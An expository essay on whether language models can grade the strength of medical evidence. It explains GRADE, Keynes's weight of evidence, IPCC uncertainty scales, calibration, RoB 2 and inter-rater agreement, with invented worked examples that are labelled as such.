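# Can Language Models Grade the Strength of Evidence?

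## Confidence in an answer and strength of the evidence for it

Grading evidence means judging how well a body of research supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The most widely used formal system for this in health care is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which sorts the evidence for an effect into four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. More than 110 guideline organizations endorse it (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023, *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarize medical research for clinicians and patients, who need to know how well supported each claim in a summary is. It therefore matters whether a model can grade the evidence for a claim or can only state its confidence in an answer.

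Asked whether baricitinib, an anti-inflammatory drug, lowers the risk of death in people with severe or critical COVID-19, a model might answer "yes, 95% confident". The World Health Organization's guideline panel instead gave an estimate of the effect and a rating of the evidence, both of which Lima and colleagues reproduce. Based on four randomized trials with 10,815 patients, the panel estimated 110 deaths per 1,000 patients on the drug and 130 per 1,000 on standard care. That is 20 fewer deaths per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 30 fewer to 8 fewer. The panel rated the certainty of this evidence as high.

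A doctor who is told only that a model is 95% confident in an answer knows how readily to bet on it, but not whether the evidence is four large trials or one small trial and a plausible mechanism. The grade alone is not enough either, because high-certainty evidence can show that a drug is useless as well as that it works. A model's confidence should also allow for its own mistakes, such as misremembering the trials, which a grade of the published evidence does not cover.

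### Five things to keep apart

| | What it describes | In the baricitinib case |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of a claim | Whether the claim matches the world | The drug lowers the risk of death, or it does not |
| Confidence | The probability, stated or implied, that a model gives to its own answer being correct | "95%" |
| Certainty of evidence | How far a body of evidence supports an estimate of an effect | High for deaths, moderate for the need for mechanical ventilation |
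| Quality of a single study | How well researchers designed and ran one study; above all its risk of bias, the chance that flaws pushed the result away from the truth | A separate judgment on each trial |
| Strength of a recommendation | How firmly a panel advises for or against a treatment | Strong or weak, depending also on harms, costs and what patients want |

Even high-quality studies can leave a body of evidence uncertain. A faultless trial can be so small that its result fits both a large benefit and none, or its patients can differ from the ones a doctor has to treat. In the baricitinib table, the grade for mechanical ventilation fell to moderate because the data gave a seriously imprecise estimate of the effect, not because of how the trials were run.

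The strength of a recommendation depends on more than the strength of the evidence. Lima and colleagues explain a strong recommendation as one that all or almost all fully informed people would follow, and a weak one as right for most people but not everybody. Low certainty usually rules out a strong recommendation, since a panel unsure of the benefits can hardly be sure that they outweigh the harms. They allow four exceptions: a life-threatening condition, an uncertain benefit with a certain harm, two equally good options of which one is safer or cheaper, and a possible catastrophe. Otherwise, they treat a strong recommendation based on low-certainty evidence as a warning sign. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations for the Appropriate Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a 2026 allergy guideline, also weighed feasibility, cost and acceptability, which left room for strong recommendations on moderate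 evidence. A person or model that takes "we strongly recommend" to mean the evidence is strong will therefore sometimes be wrong.

Confidence and certainty of evidence are the hardest pair to separate, partly because GRADE uses the language of probability. In the definition that *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* reproduces, high certainty means being "very confident" that the true effect lies close to the estimate. The standard phrasing for a moderate grade, according to the 2026 overview *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, is that a treatment "probably" reduces a risk. But certainty applies to an estimate, while confidence applies to an answer, such as "the drug lowers deaths". A panel can seriously doubt the size of an effect while hardly doubting its direction.

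### Balance and weight

The distinction predates evidence-based medicine: John Maynard Keynes (1921) gave it a chapter in *A Treatise on Probability*. For Keynes, the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while its weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but in either case "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion".

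Keynes compares two urns. One holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds them in unknown proportions, with no reason to expect more of either colour. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but the argument for that figure has more weight for the urn with known proportions.

Keynes rejected two ways of turning weight back into some kind of probability. One was to treat it as the chance that the stated probability is "right", but one half is exactly right for both urns, given what the person drawing knows. The other was to treat it as a margin of error, but margins do not always shrink as evidence accumulates, though they usually do. Suppose that early data leave a quantity somewhere between 5 and 9, most probably 5, and that later data rule out 6 and 7. Much more is now known, but the remaining possibilities may lie further apart on average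 than before.

Coins make the point with numbers. One coin has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Nobody has ever tossed the other. Assume a uniform prior for each, meaning that before any tosses every possible bias, from always tails to always heads, is equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss, after *h* heads in *n* tosses, is then

(*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This gives 501/1,002, or 0.5, for the tested coin and 1/2, also 0.5, for the untested coin. Although both estimates start at 0.5, ten heads in a row from each coin would raise the tested coin's estimate only slightly, to 511/1,012 (about 0.505), and the untested coin's much further, to 11/12 (about 0.917).

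The size of the jump depends on the prior. Most people know that ordinary coins are nearly fair, and someone whose background knowledge was equivalent to 100 earlier tosses, evenly split, would raise their probability for the untested coin only to about 0.545. But that person does have evidence about the untested coin, from other coins.

In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), the philosopher James Joyce asks how a person's beliefs reflect the weight of evidence. The probability itself reflects the balance of the evidence, while the weight affects how tightly belief gathers around particular values of the underlying chance, and so how steady the probability stays when new data arrive. In the coin example, the standard deviation of belief about the coin's bias is 0.016 for the tested coin and 0.289 for the untested one. Joyce also considers specificity, which is how far the evidence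 singles out one hypothesis from its rivals. When evidence is unspecific, Joyce thinks a range of probabilities represents a person's state of belief better than a single number does. On that view, even a uniform prior is too strong for an untossed coin, because spreading belief evenly over every bias is already a definite opinion.

Keynes's weight is similar to GRADE's certainty but not the same. Keynes held that relevant evidence always adds weight. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* recounts that the economist Jochen Runde disputed this, arguing that new evidence can reveal that we know less than we thought. In practice, GRADE matches Runde's view. When a new trial contradicts three earlier ones, a panel may well lower its rating for inconsistency, even though there is now more evidence. Counting studies is therefore not an adequate way to grade the evidence.

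### Hard cases

A practice can have respectable support and still be wrong. Doctors once promoted recombinant activated protein C for septic shock, a collapse of the circulation caused by infection, but Lima and colleagues report that later evidence showed more bleeding and no reduction in deaths. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) draws on a list of 395 such reversals, in which a randomized trial overturned a once-standard practice, and labels the practices as strongly graded but false. The list is useful for showing that grade and truth are different labels. It is a much weaker measure of how often strong evidence fails, because the grade is only "apparent" and many medical practices became standard through habit and expert opinion.

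A claim can also be true before good studies support it. In 2021 the European Society of Cardiology's heart failure guideline did not recommend SGLT2 inhibitors for patients with preserved ejection fraction, whose hearts still pump out a normal share of their blood. Trials published very shortly after the guideline's deadline gave high-certainty evidence that the drugs keep such patients out of hospital. The drugs presumably worked just as well before those trials were published. In early 2021, a model would have been right to put 70% on a benefit and to add that direct trial evidence was still thin.

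Strong evidence of no effect causes more confusion, because "strong evidence" is easily taken to mean "strong evidence in favour". Keynes argued that the weight behind a claim always equals the weight behind its denial, since whatever brings us nearer to proving one brings us nearer to disproving the other. If large trials find that a drug does nothing, confidence that it works should be low, but the certainty of the evidence can be high. Confidence may also be low if nobody has studied the drug, but then the certainty of the evidence is very low.

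Data sets can blur the distinction between confidence in an answer and the strength of the evidence for it. Tayebi Arasteh converted the letter grades of the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on screening and prevention, into four levels of evidence, and placed both D and I at "very low". An I does mean that the evidence is insufficient, but a D means that the Task Force has at least moderate certainty that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. The letters grade recommendations, and a D recommendation against a service is often well supported. Only 19 of the 20,611 graded claims are D grades labelled false, so the error can hardly affect the overall averages. It would matter a good deal in a test that used only the Task Force's grades.

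A systematic review collects and appraises all the research on a question by a stated method. In 2003 Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a mock systematic review of parachutes and found no randomized trials. The evidence for parachutes is still strong, because it includes mechanics, a long record of falls with and without them, and an effect too large for any plausible bias to explain. Critics of evidence-based medicine like the example because it seems to show that something known for certain can get a failing grade. A grader, human or machine, would give that grade only by treating "no randomized trials" as "no good evidence", which mistakes a rule of thumb for a measure of the evidence's strength. The case also differs from Lima and colleagues' exception for life-threatening conditions, where a panel strongly recommends a treatment although the evidence is poor.

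### Two scales in climate science

Climate scientists cannot run randomized trials on planets, and their field has gone further than medicine in reporting probability and evidence side by side. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines both.

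The IPCC's likelihood scale assigns words to probabilities: "very likely" means 90 to 100%, "likely" 66 to 100%, "about as likely as not" 33 to 66%, and so on down to "exceptionally unlikely", 0 to 1%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and has no numbers. Authors choose a level by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement among its sources (low, medium or high). Mastrandrea and colleagues write that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". This can confuse readers from machine learning, where "confidence" means a probability. The IPCC's *confidence* corresponds to strength of evidence, and its *likelihood* to what people usually call a model's confidence.

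The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) uses the scales together in one sentence about equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It gives a very likely range of 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence). This single probability statement has two evidence ratings because the research rules out low values more securely than high ones. Earlier estimates of climate sensitivity are a real counterpart to the coins. The IPCC's reports of 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013 all gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, while the research behind that range kept growing.

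Two rules in the IPCC guidance note are relevant to language models. First, authors who do not know how likely something is must describe the evidence and agreement instead of writing "about as likely as not". This rule would forbid reporting 0.5 for the untossed coin as if it were a finding. Second, authors may give a probability without a confidence level only if that level is high or very high. Readers of an IPCC report can therefore infer something about the evidence from a bare probability, which they cannot do when a chatbot writes "90%".

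The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) describes confidence in the Fourth Assessment Report as expressing the correctness of the underlying data, models or analyses. Its levels had numbers, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. In *more fun with uncertainty guidance*, Pielke (2011) based a quiz on the report's remark that authors could have high confidence that a tossed coin is about as likely as not to land heads. Read literally, that means an 8 in 10 chance that the chance of heads lies between 33 and 66%. The 2010 note removed the numbers from the confidence scale. Even so, *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC special reports, cites criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. IPCC authors are specialists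 with written instructions and years to draft, which suggests that keeping the scales apart is hard for people too.

### What calibration measures

Researchers who test a model's confidence mostly test its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. A model that assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers is well calibrated at that level if 80 of them are correct, and overconfident if only 60 are.

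The Brier score puts a number on the quality of such forecasts. For each answer, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was correct or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average over all answers, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. An answer at 90% costs 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. Suppose that a model answers ten questions and gets eight right:

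| Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% on every answer | 0.25 |
| 80% on every answer | 0.16 |
| 99% on every answer | 0.196 |
| 95% on the eight correct answers, 20% on the two wrong ones | 0.01 |

Among models that state the same figure every time, the one that honestly reports 80% scores best. In general, a forecaster who believes that the probability is *p* expects the lowest penalty from reporting *p*, which is why the Brier score appeals to people who want to reward calibration in training. The model in the last row scores far better still because its stated confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones. The score rewards this separation as well as calibration.

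Neither measure reflects how much evidence supports an answer. A forecast of 0.5 for the next toss of each coin gets a penalty of 0.25, whichever way the coin lands. Similarly, suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 100 medical claims, of which 50 rest on large trials and 50 on single small studies in a field where small studies usually hold up. If 45 claims in each group prove true, the model is perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't tell from the 90% whether a claim rests on large trials or a single small study.

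Claims with poor support probably turn out false more often, so a well-calibrated model should on average be less confident about them. But a reader cannot work out the evidence grade for a particular treatment from this correlation. Current models may not show even the correlation, since Tayebi Arasteh, citing earlier studies, describes their stated certainty as weakly calibrated.

### Does one probability already contain the evidence?

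Some people who take probability seriously will find all this redundant, because a rational probability already takes account of all the evidence a person has. If both coins come out at 0.5, even odds are fair on the next toss of either, and calling one of them "well tested" doesn't change the bet. Keynes himself found it hard to think of a clear example in which weight should change a decision, and was not sure that the theory had much practical significance. But he didn't drop the idea. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points out that in the *General Theory* he warned against relying on matters that are "very uncertain", and referred readers to the chapter on weight to explain that he did not mean "very improbable".

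The best way to distinguish the two beliefs is to ask how far new evidence would move each one. After ten heads in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss rises from 0.5 to 0.505 for the tested coin and to 0.917 for the untested one. The coins can't be told apart from the initial 0.5 alone. The difference also matters before any new tosses when a bet covers more than one of them. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/3 for the untested coin and barely above 1/4 for the tested one.

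The weight of evidence also matters to anyone who can gather more before acting. Suppose a gambler can bet £100 at even money on either side of a coin, and can watch one toss first. With the untested coin, that toss raises the probability of the side that came up to 2/3, which makes the bet worth about £33 on average. With the tested coin, the same toss makes it worth about 10 pence. Keynes saw that when knowledge is slight but can be increased, it is often best to acquire more, but he could find no principle for when to stop. Doctors and research funders face that decision whenever they choose between adopting a treatment now and running another trial, and the probability that the treatment works is not enough to settle it.

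As defenders of a single probability can point out, a person's full set of probabilities still reflects the weight of the evidence, because it includes how likely each further result is and what to believe after it. The coin calculations depend on this. But a reader gets only one number from that set, and an evidence grade is a rough way to restore some of the missing information.

The reply suggests a test for language models as well, in which a model gives a probability, is told about a new trial, and gives a probability again. An answer that hardly changes is a sign of strong evidence only if the original belief was based on evidence. Someone who is convinced that a coin is fair without having tossed it will also stay near 0.5 after ten heads, out of stubbornness.

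## How GRADE and risk-of-bias tools produce a rating

A GRADE rating covers all the studies of one outcome in one comparison, such as deaths among people on a drug versus people on a placebo. One treatment can therefore have several ratings. Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews, requires GRADE in its reviews. A chapter of its handbook, *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of compression stockings on long flights, where the ratings differ across three outcomes from the same nine trials. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless clots in deep veins is high-certainty. For clots in surface veins it is moderate, because the confidence interval includes a small increase. For swollen legs it is low, because the researchers measured swelling on an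 unvalidated scale and without blinding.

A rater begins with the type of study. Evidence from randomized trials, which assign treatment by chance, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies usually starts at low because of confounding: people who take a treatment often differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their health. The rater then considers five reasons to lower the rating and three to raise it. A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two, but the rating can't go below "very low". Ideally, two people do this independently and then resolve any disagreements.

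### What the four levels claim

*Rapid reviews methods series* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2024) defines each level. The standard wording in the last column comes from *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), part of a simplified restatement of GRADE.

| Level | Claim about the true effect | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | It lies on the stated side of a threshold, or within a stated range | "improves" |
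| Moderate | It is likely to be close to the estimate, but could be substantially different | "likely improves" |
| Low | It may be substantially different from the estimate | "may improve" |
| Very low | It is likely to be substantially different from the estimate | "we are very uncertain" |

The levels have no probabilities attached, and they mean little until the rater chooses a threshold. Guyatt and colleagues let raters grade either the evidence that a treatment has any effect or the evidence that its effect exceeds the minimal important difference, the smallest change patients would consider important. If the pooled estimate falls short of that difference, raters grade the evidence for "little to no effect" instead.

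The same data can receive different grades depending on the threshold a rater chooses. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the pooled result was 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The whole interval shows a benefit, so a rater who asks only whether the drugs reduce deaths finds no problem with precision. A rater who regards 10 deaths per 1,000 as the smallest important difference lowers the grade by one level, because the true reduction could be as small as 6. If the smallest important difference were 5, the rater would not lower the grade.

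### Five reasons to lower a rating, three to raise it

**Risk of bias** lowers the rating when flawed studies dominate the evidence. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests two cut-offs for "dominate", either at least 55% or more than 65% of the weight in the pooled analysis. Below the cut-off, raters compare the results of the flawed studies with those of the sound ones. If the results are similar, the flaws probably had little effect, and raters use all the studies without lowering the rating. If the results differ, raters use only the sound studies. One review of corticosteroids for pneumonia used only the sound trials for length of hospital stay, because they showed a reduction of 1 day while the flawed trials showed 4.4 days.

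Reviewers also have to decide which studies count as having a high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that set the threshold at one, two, and three failed items. They say the right choice depends on how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, and they write, "We do not know the answer and are unlikely ever to know."

**Inconsistency** means unexplained variation between the studies' results. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) says raters should look at how far the estimates differ, how much their confidence intervals overlap, and whether most of them fall on the same side of the threshold. Software also reports I², roughly the percentage of the variation that goes beyond chance, but the paper advises caution with it because very large trials, for instance, can produce a high I² from trivial differences. Variety among the patients is not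 by itself a reason to downgrade. If a drug works about equally well in the young and the old, the finding applies more widely.

**Indirectness** means that the studies answer a slightly different question from the one the reviewers asked. The patients may be younger or have another disease, or expert surgeons may have performed an operation that ordinary hospitals will have to offer. Trials may have measured cholesterol when patients care about heart attacks. They may also have compared drug A with placebo and drug B with placebo, but never A with B.

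**Imprecision** lowers the rating by one level when the confidence interval crosses the chosen threshold, and usually by two when the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. In Guyatt and colleagues' example of a reduced steroid dose for vasculitis, the estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. They also suggest working backwards from the wording, so that if "may reduce deaths" seems a fairer summary than "likely reduces deaths", the rating should drop two levels. That is sensible advice for a panel, but it lets the rater's overall impression determine the rating that is supposed to justify that impression.

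**Publication bias** arises when researchers or companies leave disappointing studies unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues cite 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Reviewers can seldom see the missing trials, so they look for warning signs, such as a set of small studies that are all commercially funded.

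The reasons for raising a rating apply mainly to observational studies. A *large effect* can add one level if the risk ratio (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2. Confounding rarely produces effects of that size. For example, the odds of sudden infant death are about 4.5 times as high for babies who sleep on their fronts as for those who sleep on their backs. A *dose-response gradient*, in which larger doses go with larger effects, can also add a level. But confounding can also produce such a gradient. Studies once linked higher coffee intake to a higher risk of pancreatic cancer because heavy smokers drank more coffee.

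The remaining reason for an upgrade is that *every plausible bias works against the finding*. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of higher death rates in for-profit American hospitals. Patients in the not-for-profit hospitals were probably sicker, so a fair comparison would have widened the gap.

Guyatt and colleagues also list treatments whose benefit was so obvious that nobody thought a formal study was worthwhile, such as insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis and dialysis for terminal kidney failure.

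### Rating a single trial with RoB 2

Before raters can judge the risk of bias across a body of evidence, they have to judge it in each study. Cochrane's current tool for randomized trials is RoB 2, which Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019) introduced in *RoB 2*. An assessment applies to one result from a trial, because the same trial can count deaths reliably and measure pain badly. It covers five domains:

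- the randomization process
- deviations from the intended treatments
- missing outcome data
- measurement of the outcome
- selection of the reported result from several that the investigators could have reported

Within each domain, assessors answer signalling questions about what happened in the trial, choosing from "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". A rule converts the answers into a proposed judgment of low risk, some concerns or high risk, treating "probably yes" as "yes" and "probably no" as "no". Assessors may override the proposal if they explain why. The overall judgment is generally that of the worst domain, but assessors may also judge a result high-risk if several domains are rated "some concerns".

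The official guidance, *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, by Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), gives this rule for missing outcome data:

| 3.1 Data for all or nearly all participants? | 3.2 Evidence that missing data did not bias the result? | 3.3 Could missingness depend on the true outcome? | 3.4 Is it likely that it did? | Proposed judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
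| Yes | | | | Low |
| No, or no information | Yes | | | Low |
| No, or no information | No | No | | Low |
| No, or no information | No | Yes, or no information | No | Some concerns |
| No, or no information | No | Yes, or no information | Yes, or no information | High |

In an invented trial of an inhaler, with hospital admission as the outcome, the investigators randomized 290 people to each group and lost track of 50 in each, so they have data for 83%. The answer to 3.1 is "no". They did not test whether different assumptions about the missing people would change the result, so 3.2 is also "no". People might well drop out because of their health, so 3.3 is "yes". Most of those who left the inhaler group said that their breathing had got worse, while most of those who left the placebo group had moved house. That makes 3.4 "yes", and the proposed judgment under the rule is high risk. Because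 one domain is high, the overall judgment is high too.

The last answer decided the result, since "probably no" for 3.4 would have led the rule to propose some concerns. *Risk-of-bias assessment using Cochrane's revised tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Crocker, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in assessing 860 results from 113 studies, which took almost six hours of staff time per study. Read literally, the guidance pushed nearly every result with missing data to high risk, even where only 5.1% of participants had died in each group, so the team set its own cut-offs. They took "nearly all" to mean no more than 5% missing, rated anything above 45% as high risk, and in between considered how well the losses balanced.

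Even deciding when to answer "no information" takes some judgment. If a report from an experienced trials unit doesn't say how the computer generated the random sequence, Higgins and colleagues recommend answering "probably yes" for adequate randomization, because the omission is probably due to a journal's word limit. An assessor needs some knowledge of trials units and journals to make that inference.

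Crocker's team had to guess a good deal before it could apply RoB 2's fixed rules. Yet *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which writes out those rules to test language models, describes RoB 2 as a process that "eliminates subjective guesswork".

### ROBINS-I for non-randomized studies

ROBINS-I has the same structure of domains, signalling questions and rules, but it is for studies that did not assign treatments at random, so the main concern is confounding. In version 2, whose development group includes Sterne, Mathur and colleagues (2025), assessors first list the factors that could confound the result and check for flaws severe enough to end the assessment. They then judge the risk of bias in each of seven domains as low, moderate, serious or critical.

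In GRADE, raters who use ROBINS-I start observational evidence at high instead of low, because the tool already accounts for confounding. Schünemann and colleagues expect them to take off two levels for the lack of randomization in nearly every case, so the final grade should be the same.

### An invented example, from "high" to the final grade

Suppose that reviewers want to know whether the inhaler keeps adults with chronic lung disease out of hospital for six months. All the numbers here are invented. Five small trials compared it with a placebo inhaler:

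| Trial | Admitted, inhaler | Admitted, placebo | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Weight | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 of 240 | 50 of 240 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | 30% | High |
| B | 33 of 220 | 44 of 220 | 0.75 (0.50 to 1.13) | 29% | High |
| C | 11 of 110 | 24 of 110 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.89) | 11% | Low |
| D | 25 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.25 (0.74 to 2.10) | 18% | Low |
| E | 14 of 90 | 18 of 90 | 0.78 (0.41 to 1.47) | 12% | Low |
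| All | 115 of 760 | 156 of 760 | 0.75 (0.60 to 0.93) | 100% | |

Trial A had missing patients. In Trial B, the two inhalers tasted different, so the doctors who decided on admissions could guess which inhaler each patient had.

To pool the trials, the reviewers average the logarithms of the risk ratios and give more weight to the more precise trials. A trial's weight is 1 divided by the variance of its log risk ratio. With *a* admissions among *n*₁ people on the inhaler and *c* among *n*₂ on placebo, that variance is

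1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*c* − 1/*n*₂.

For Trial A this is 0.0429, which gives a weight of 23.3 out of a total of 78.6, or 30%. To measure heterogeneity, the reviewers square each trial's distance from the pooled result, multiply the square by the trial's weight, and add up the products. The sum, *Q*, is 6.45. With five trials, chance alone would produce a *Q* of about 4, so I² is (6.45 − 4) / 6.45, or 38%.

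Without the inhaler, about 200 in 1,000 such patients are admitted to hospital. A risk ratio of 0.75 therefore means 50 fewer admissions per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 80 fewer to 14 fewer.

Two careful raters, Anna and Ben, grade the evidence that the inhaler prevents an important number of admissions. The evidence comes from randomized trials, so its rating starts at high.

The flawed trials carry 59% of the weight, which is above the 55% cut-off that Anna and Ben both use. They each lower the rating by one level for risk of bias, which leaves it at moderate.

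Neither rater takes off a level for inconsistency. Trials C and D found effects in opposite directions, and their intervals barely overlap, but four of the five estimates show an important benefit and an I² of 38% is not alarming.

*Indirectness.* The average participant was 58 and had no heart disease. Many patients with this lung disease are over 70, and many have heart disease. Anna and Ben suspect that the inhaler works about as well for older patients, so they leave the grade unchanged.

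The raters have no grounds to downgrade for publication bias, because public funders paid for all five trials and a search of trial registries finds no other trials.

*Imprecision.* Anna thinks that 20 admissions per 1,000 is the smallest reduction worth having, because the inhaler is a nuisance to use. The confidence interval includes reductions as small as 14, so she takes off another level. Ben thinks that even a reduction of 10 would be worth having, and the whole interval is above that, so he takes off nothing.

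Anna and Ben read the same trials and made no mistakes, but Anna rates the certainty of the evidence low, meaning the inhaler *may* prevent an important number of admissions, while Ben rates it moderate, meaning it *likely* does.

Anna and Ben could also have disagreed about risk of bias. A rater with the 65% cut-off would not say that the flawed trials dominate. The pooled risk ratio is 0.69 in the flawed trials and 0.83 in the sound ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.42), so this rater might well use all five trials without a downgrade. If the rater also used Ben's threshold for imprecision, the evidence would stay at high, two levels above Anna's grade.

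Another rater might accept both of Anna's concerns but notice that each is a close call: 59% against a cut-off of 55%, and 14 admissions against a threshold of 20. That rater might decide that two marginal problems justify only one downgrade. Guyatt and colleagues say that close calls about individual studies may bear on later decisions, but there is no formula for how to account for them.

Raters can also disagree because the guidance differs. Schünemann and colleagues treat precision as adequate if the interval excludes no effect and the trials together are at least as large as one properly planned trial would be. To detect a fall in admissions from 20% to 15% with the usual error rates, such a trial would need about 1,800 people. The five trials here have 1,520, which gives Ben a reason to lower the rating by one level. *Core GRADE 2* reserves the size check for implausibly large effects,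 with a relative reduction above 30 or 40%. The reduction here is 25%, so the check would not apply.

The arithmetic also depends on the choice of statistical model. The calculation above assumes that the inhaler has the same true effect in every trial. A random-effects model lets the true effect vary, and with the standard method it gives a wider interval, from 88 fewer admissions per 1,000 to 1 fewer. Ben now takes off a level for imprecision as well. The model also weights the trials more evenly, which lowers the flawed trials' share to 52%, below the 55% cut-off. If Anna and Ben then decide that the sound and flawed trials broadly agree, neither takes off a level for bias, and both end at moderate.

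### Lookup, arithmetic and judgment

Producing these ratings involves three kinds of steps, which are lookup, arithmetic and judgment. Lookup means finding a fact in a report or a line in a rule. Arithmetic means calculating something from those facts. Judgment means deciding what neither the reports nor the rules settle.

| | GRADE | RoB 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Study design and starting level; numbers of patients and events; who paid for the trials | What the report says about blinding and dropouts; the proposed judgment for a given set of answers |
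| Arithmetic | Weights, pooled risk ratio, confidence interval and I²; admissions prevented per 1,000; the flawed trials' share of the weight | Percentage of participants with missing data |
| Judgment | The smallest effect that matters; how indirect is too indirect; when flawed trials dominate; whether two concerns justify one downgrade or two | Whether people probably dropped out because of their health; whether several "some concerns" add up to high risk; when to override the rule |

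*Development of ROBUST-RCT* (Wang, Keitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler alternative to RoB 2 that divides the assessment in much the same way. An assessor first records what happened, such as whether the participants were blinded, and then judges how much bias it caused. Reviewers may do only the first step.

Tests of a GRADE checklist suggest where people disagree. In *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*, Meader, King and colleagues (2014) split GRADE into separate questions. They found almost perfect agreement on imprecision but less than chance agreement on whether a trial's patients and treatments fitted the question. They explain that imprecision takes less judgment. That was true with their checklist, which had no explicit question about the smallest effect that matters, but not for Anna and Ben.

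The division also affects what counts as an error when a language model does the rating. If a model gives Trial A's loss of participants as 5%, anyone can show that the figure is wrong by checking the trial report, and can find an error in a confidence interval by recalculating it. But if a model sets the smallest important difference at 20 admissions when a panel chose 10, its choice differs from the panel's but is not necessarily wrong.

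## How far trained people agree on ratings

Anna's and Ben's ratings differed by one level, though neither of them made a mistake. To find out how often real raters differ like this, researchers have several people rate the same evidence separately. The results range from near-perfect agreement to none. Some of this variation comes from the raters and their tools, and some from the statistic that most of the studies report.

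### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose that two reviewers rate 100 trials as having a low or high risk of bias, and give the same rating to 85 of them. If both call nearly every trial low-risk, they will agree most of the time even if neither reads the trials. Kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each rating,

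κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value is worse than chance. The same 85% can give very different kappas:

| Both say low | Both say high | Split | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 15 | 85% | 78% | 0.31 |
| 42 | 43 | 15 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |

In the top row, if the 15 splits fall 8 one way and 7 the other, one reviewer rates 88 trials low and the other rates 87 low. Chance agreement is then 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 ≈ 0.781, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

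The low figure reflects real disagreement about which trials are high-risk. In the top row, the two reviewers agreed on only 5 of the 20 trials that either of them rated high-risk, compared with 43 of 58 in the bottom row. But the reviewers in the top row need not be less skilled. Two people who each misjudge about 8% of trials, independently of each other, would produce both rows if about 5% of the trials were truly high-risk in the top row and about half were in the bottom row. Kappas from different sets of trials therefore cannot simply be ranked.

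In *Effectiveness of booster strategies to promote physical activity maintenance*, a 2025 review, the average kappa for risk of bias was 0.35 and chance agreement was 0.57, which implies that pairs of raters agreed about 72% of the time. The review attributes the low kappa to most ratings falling in the same category.

Some researchers use other statistics for lopsided samples. *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools*, for example, also reports Kilem Gwet's coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. Gwet's coefficient is about 0.81 for the top row of the table and 0.70 for the bottom row, which reverses the order kappa gives.

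Plain kappa ignores the order of GRADE's levels, so it counts "high" against "moderate" as the same disagreement as "high" against "very low". Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* (Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues, 2015) uses weights for four grades that give a one-level difference 8/9 of full credit, a two-level difference 5/9 and a three-level difference none. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated rather than from the raters.

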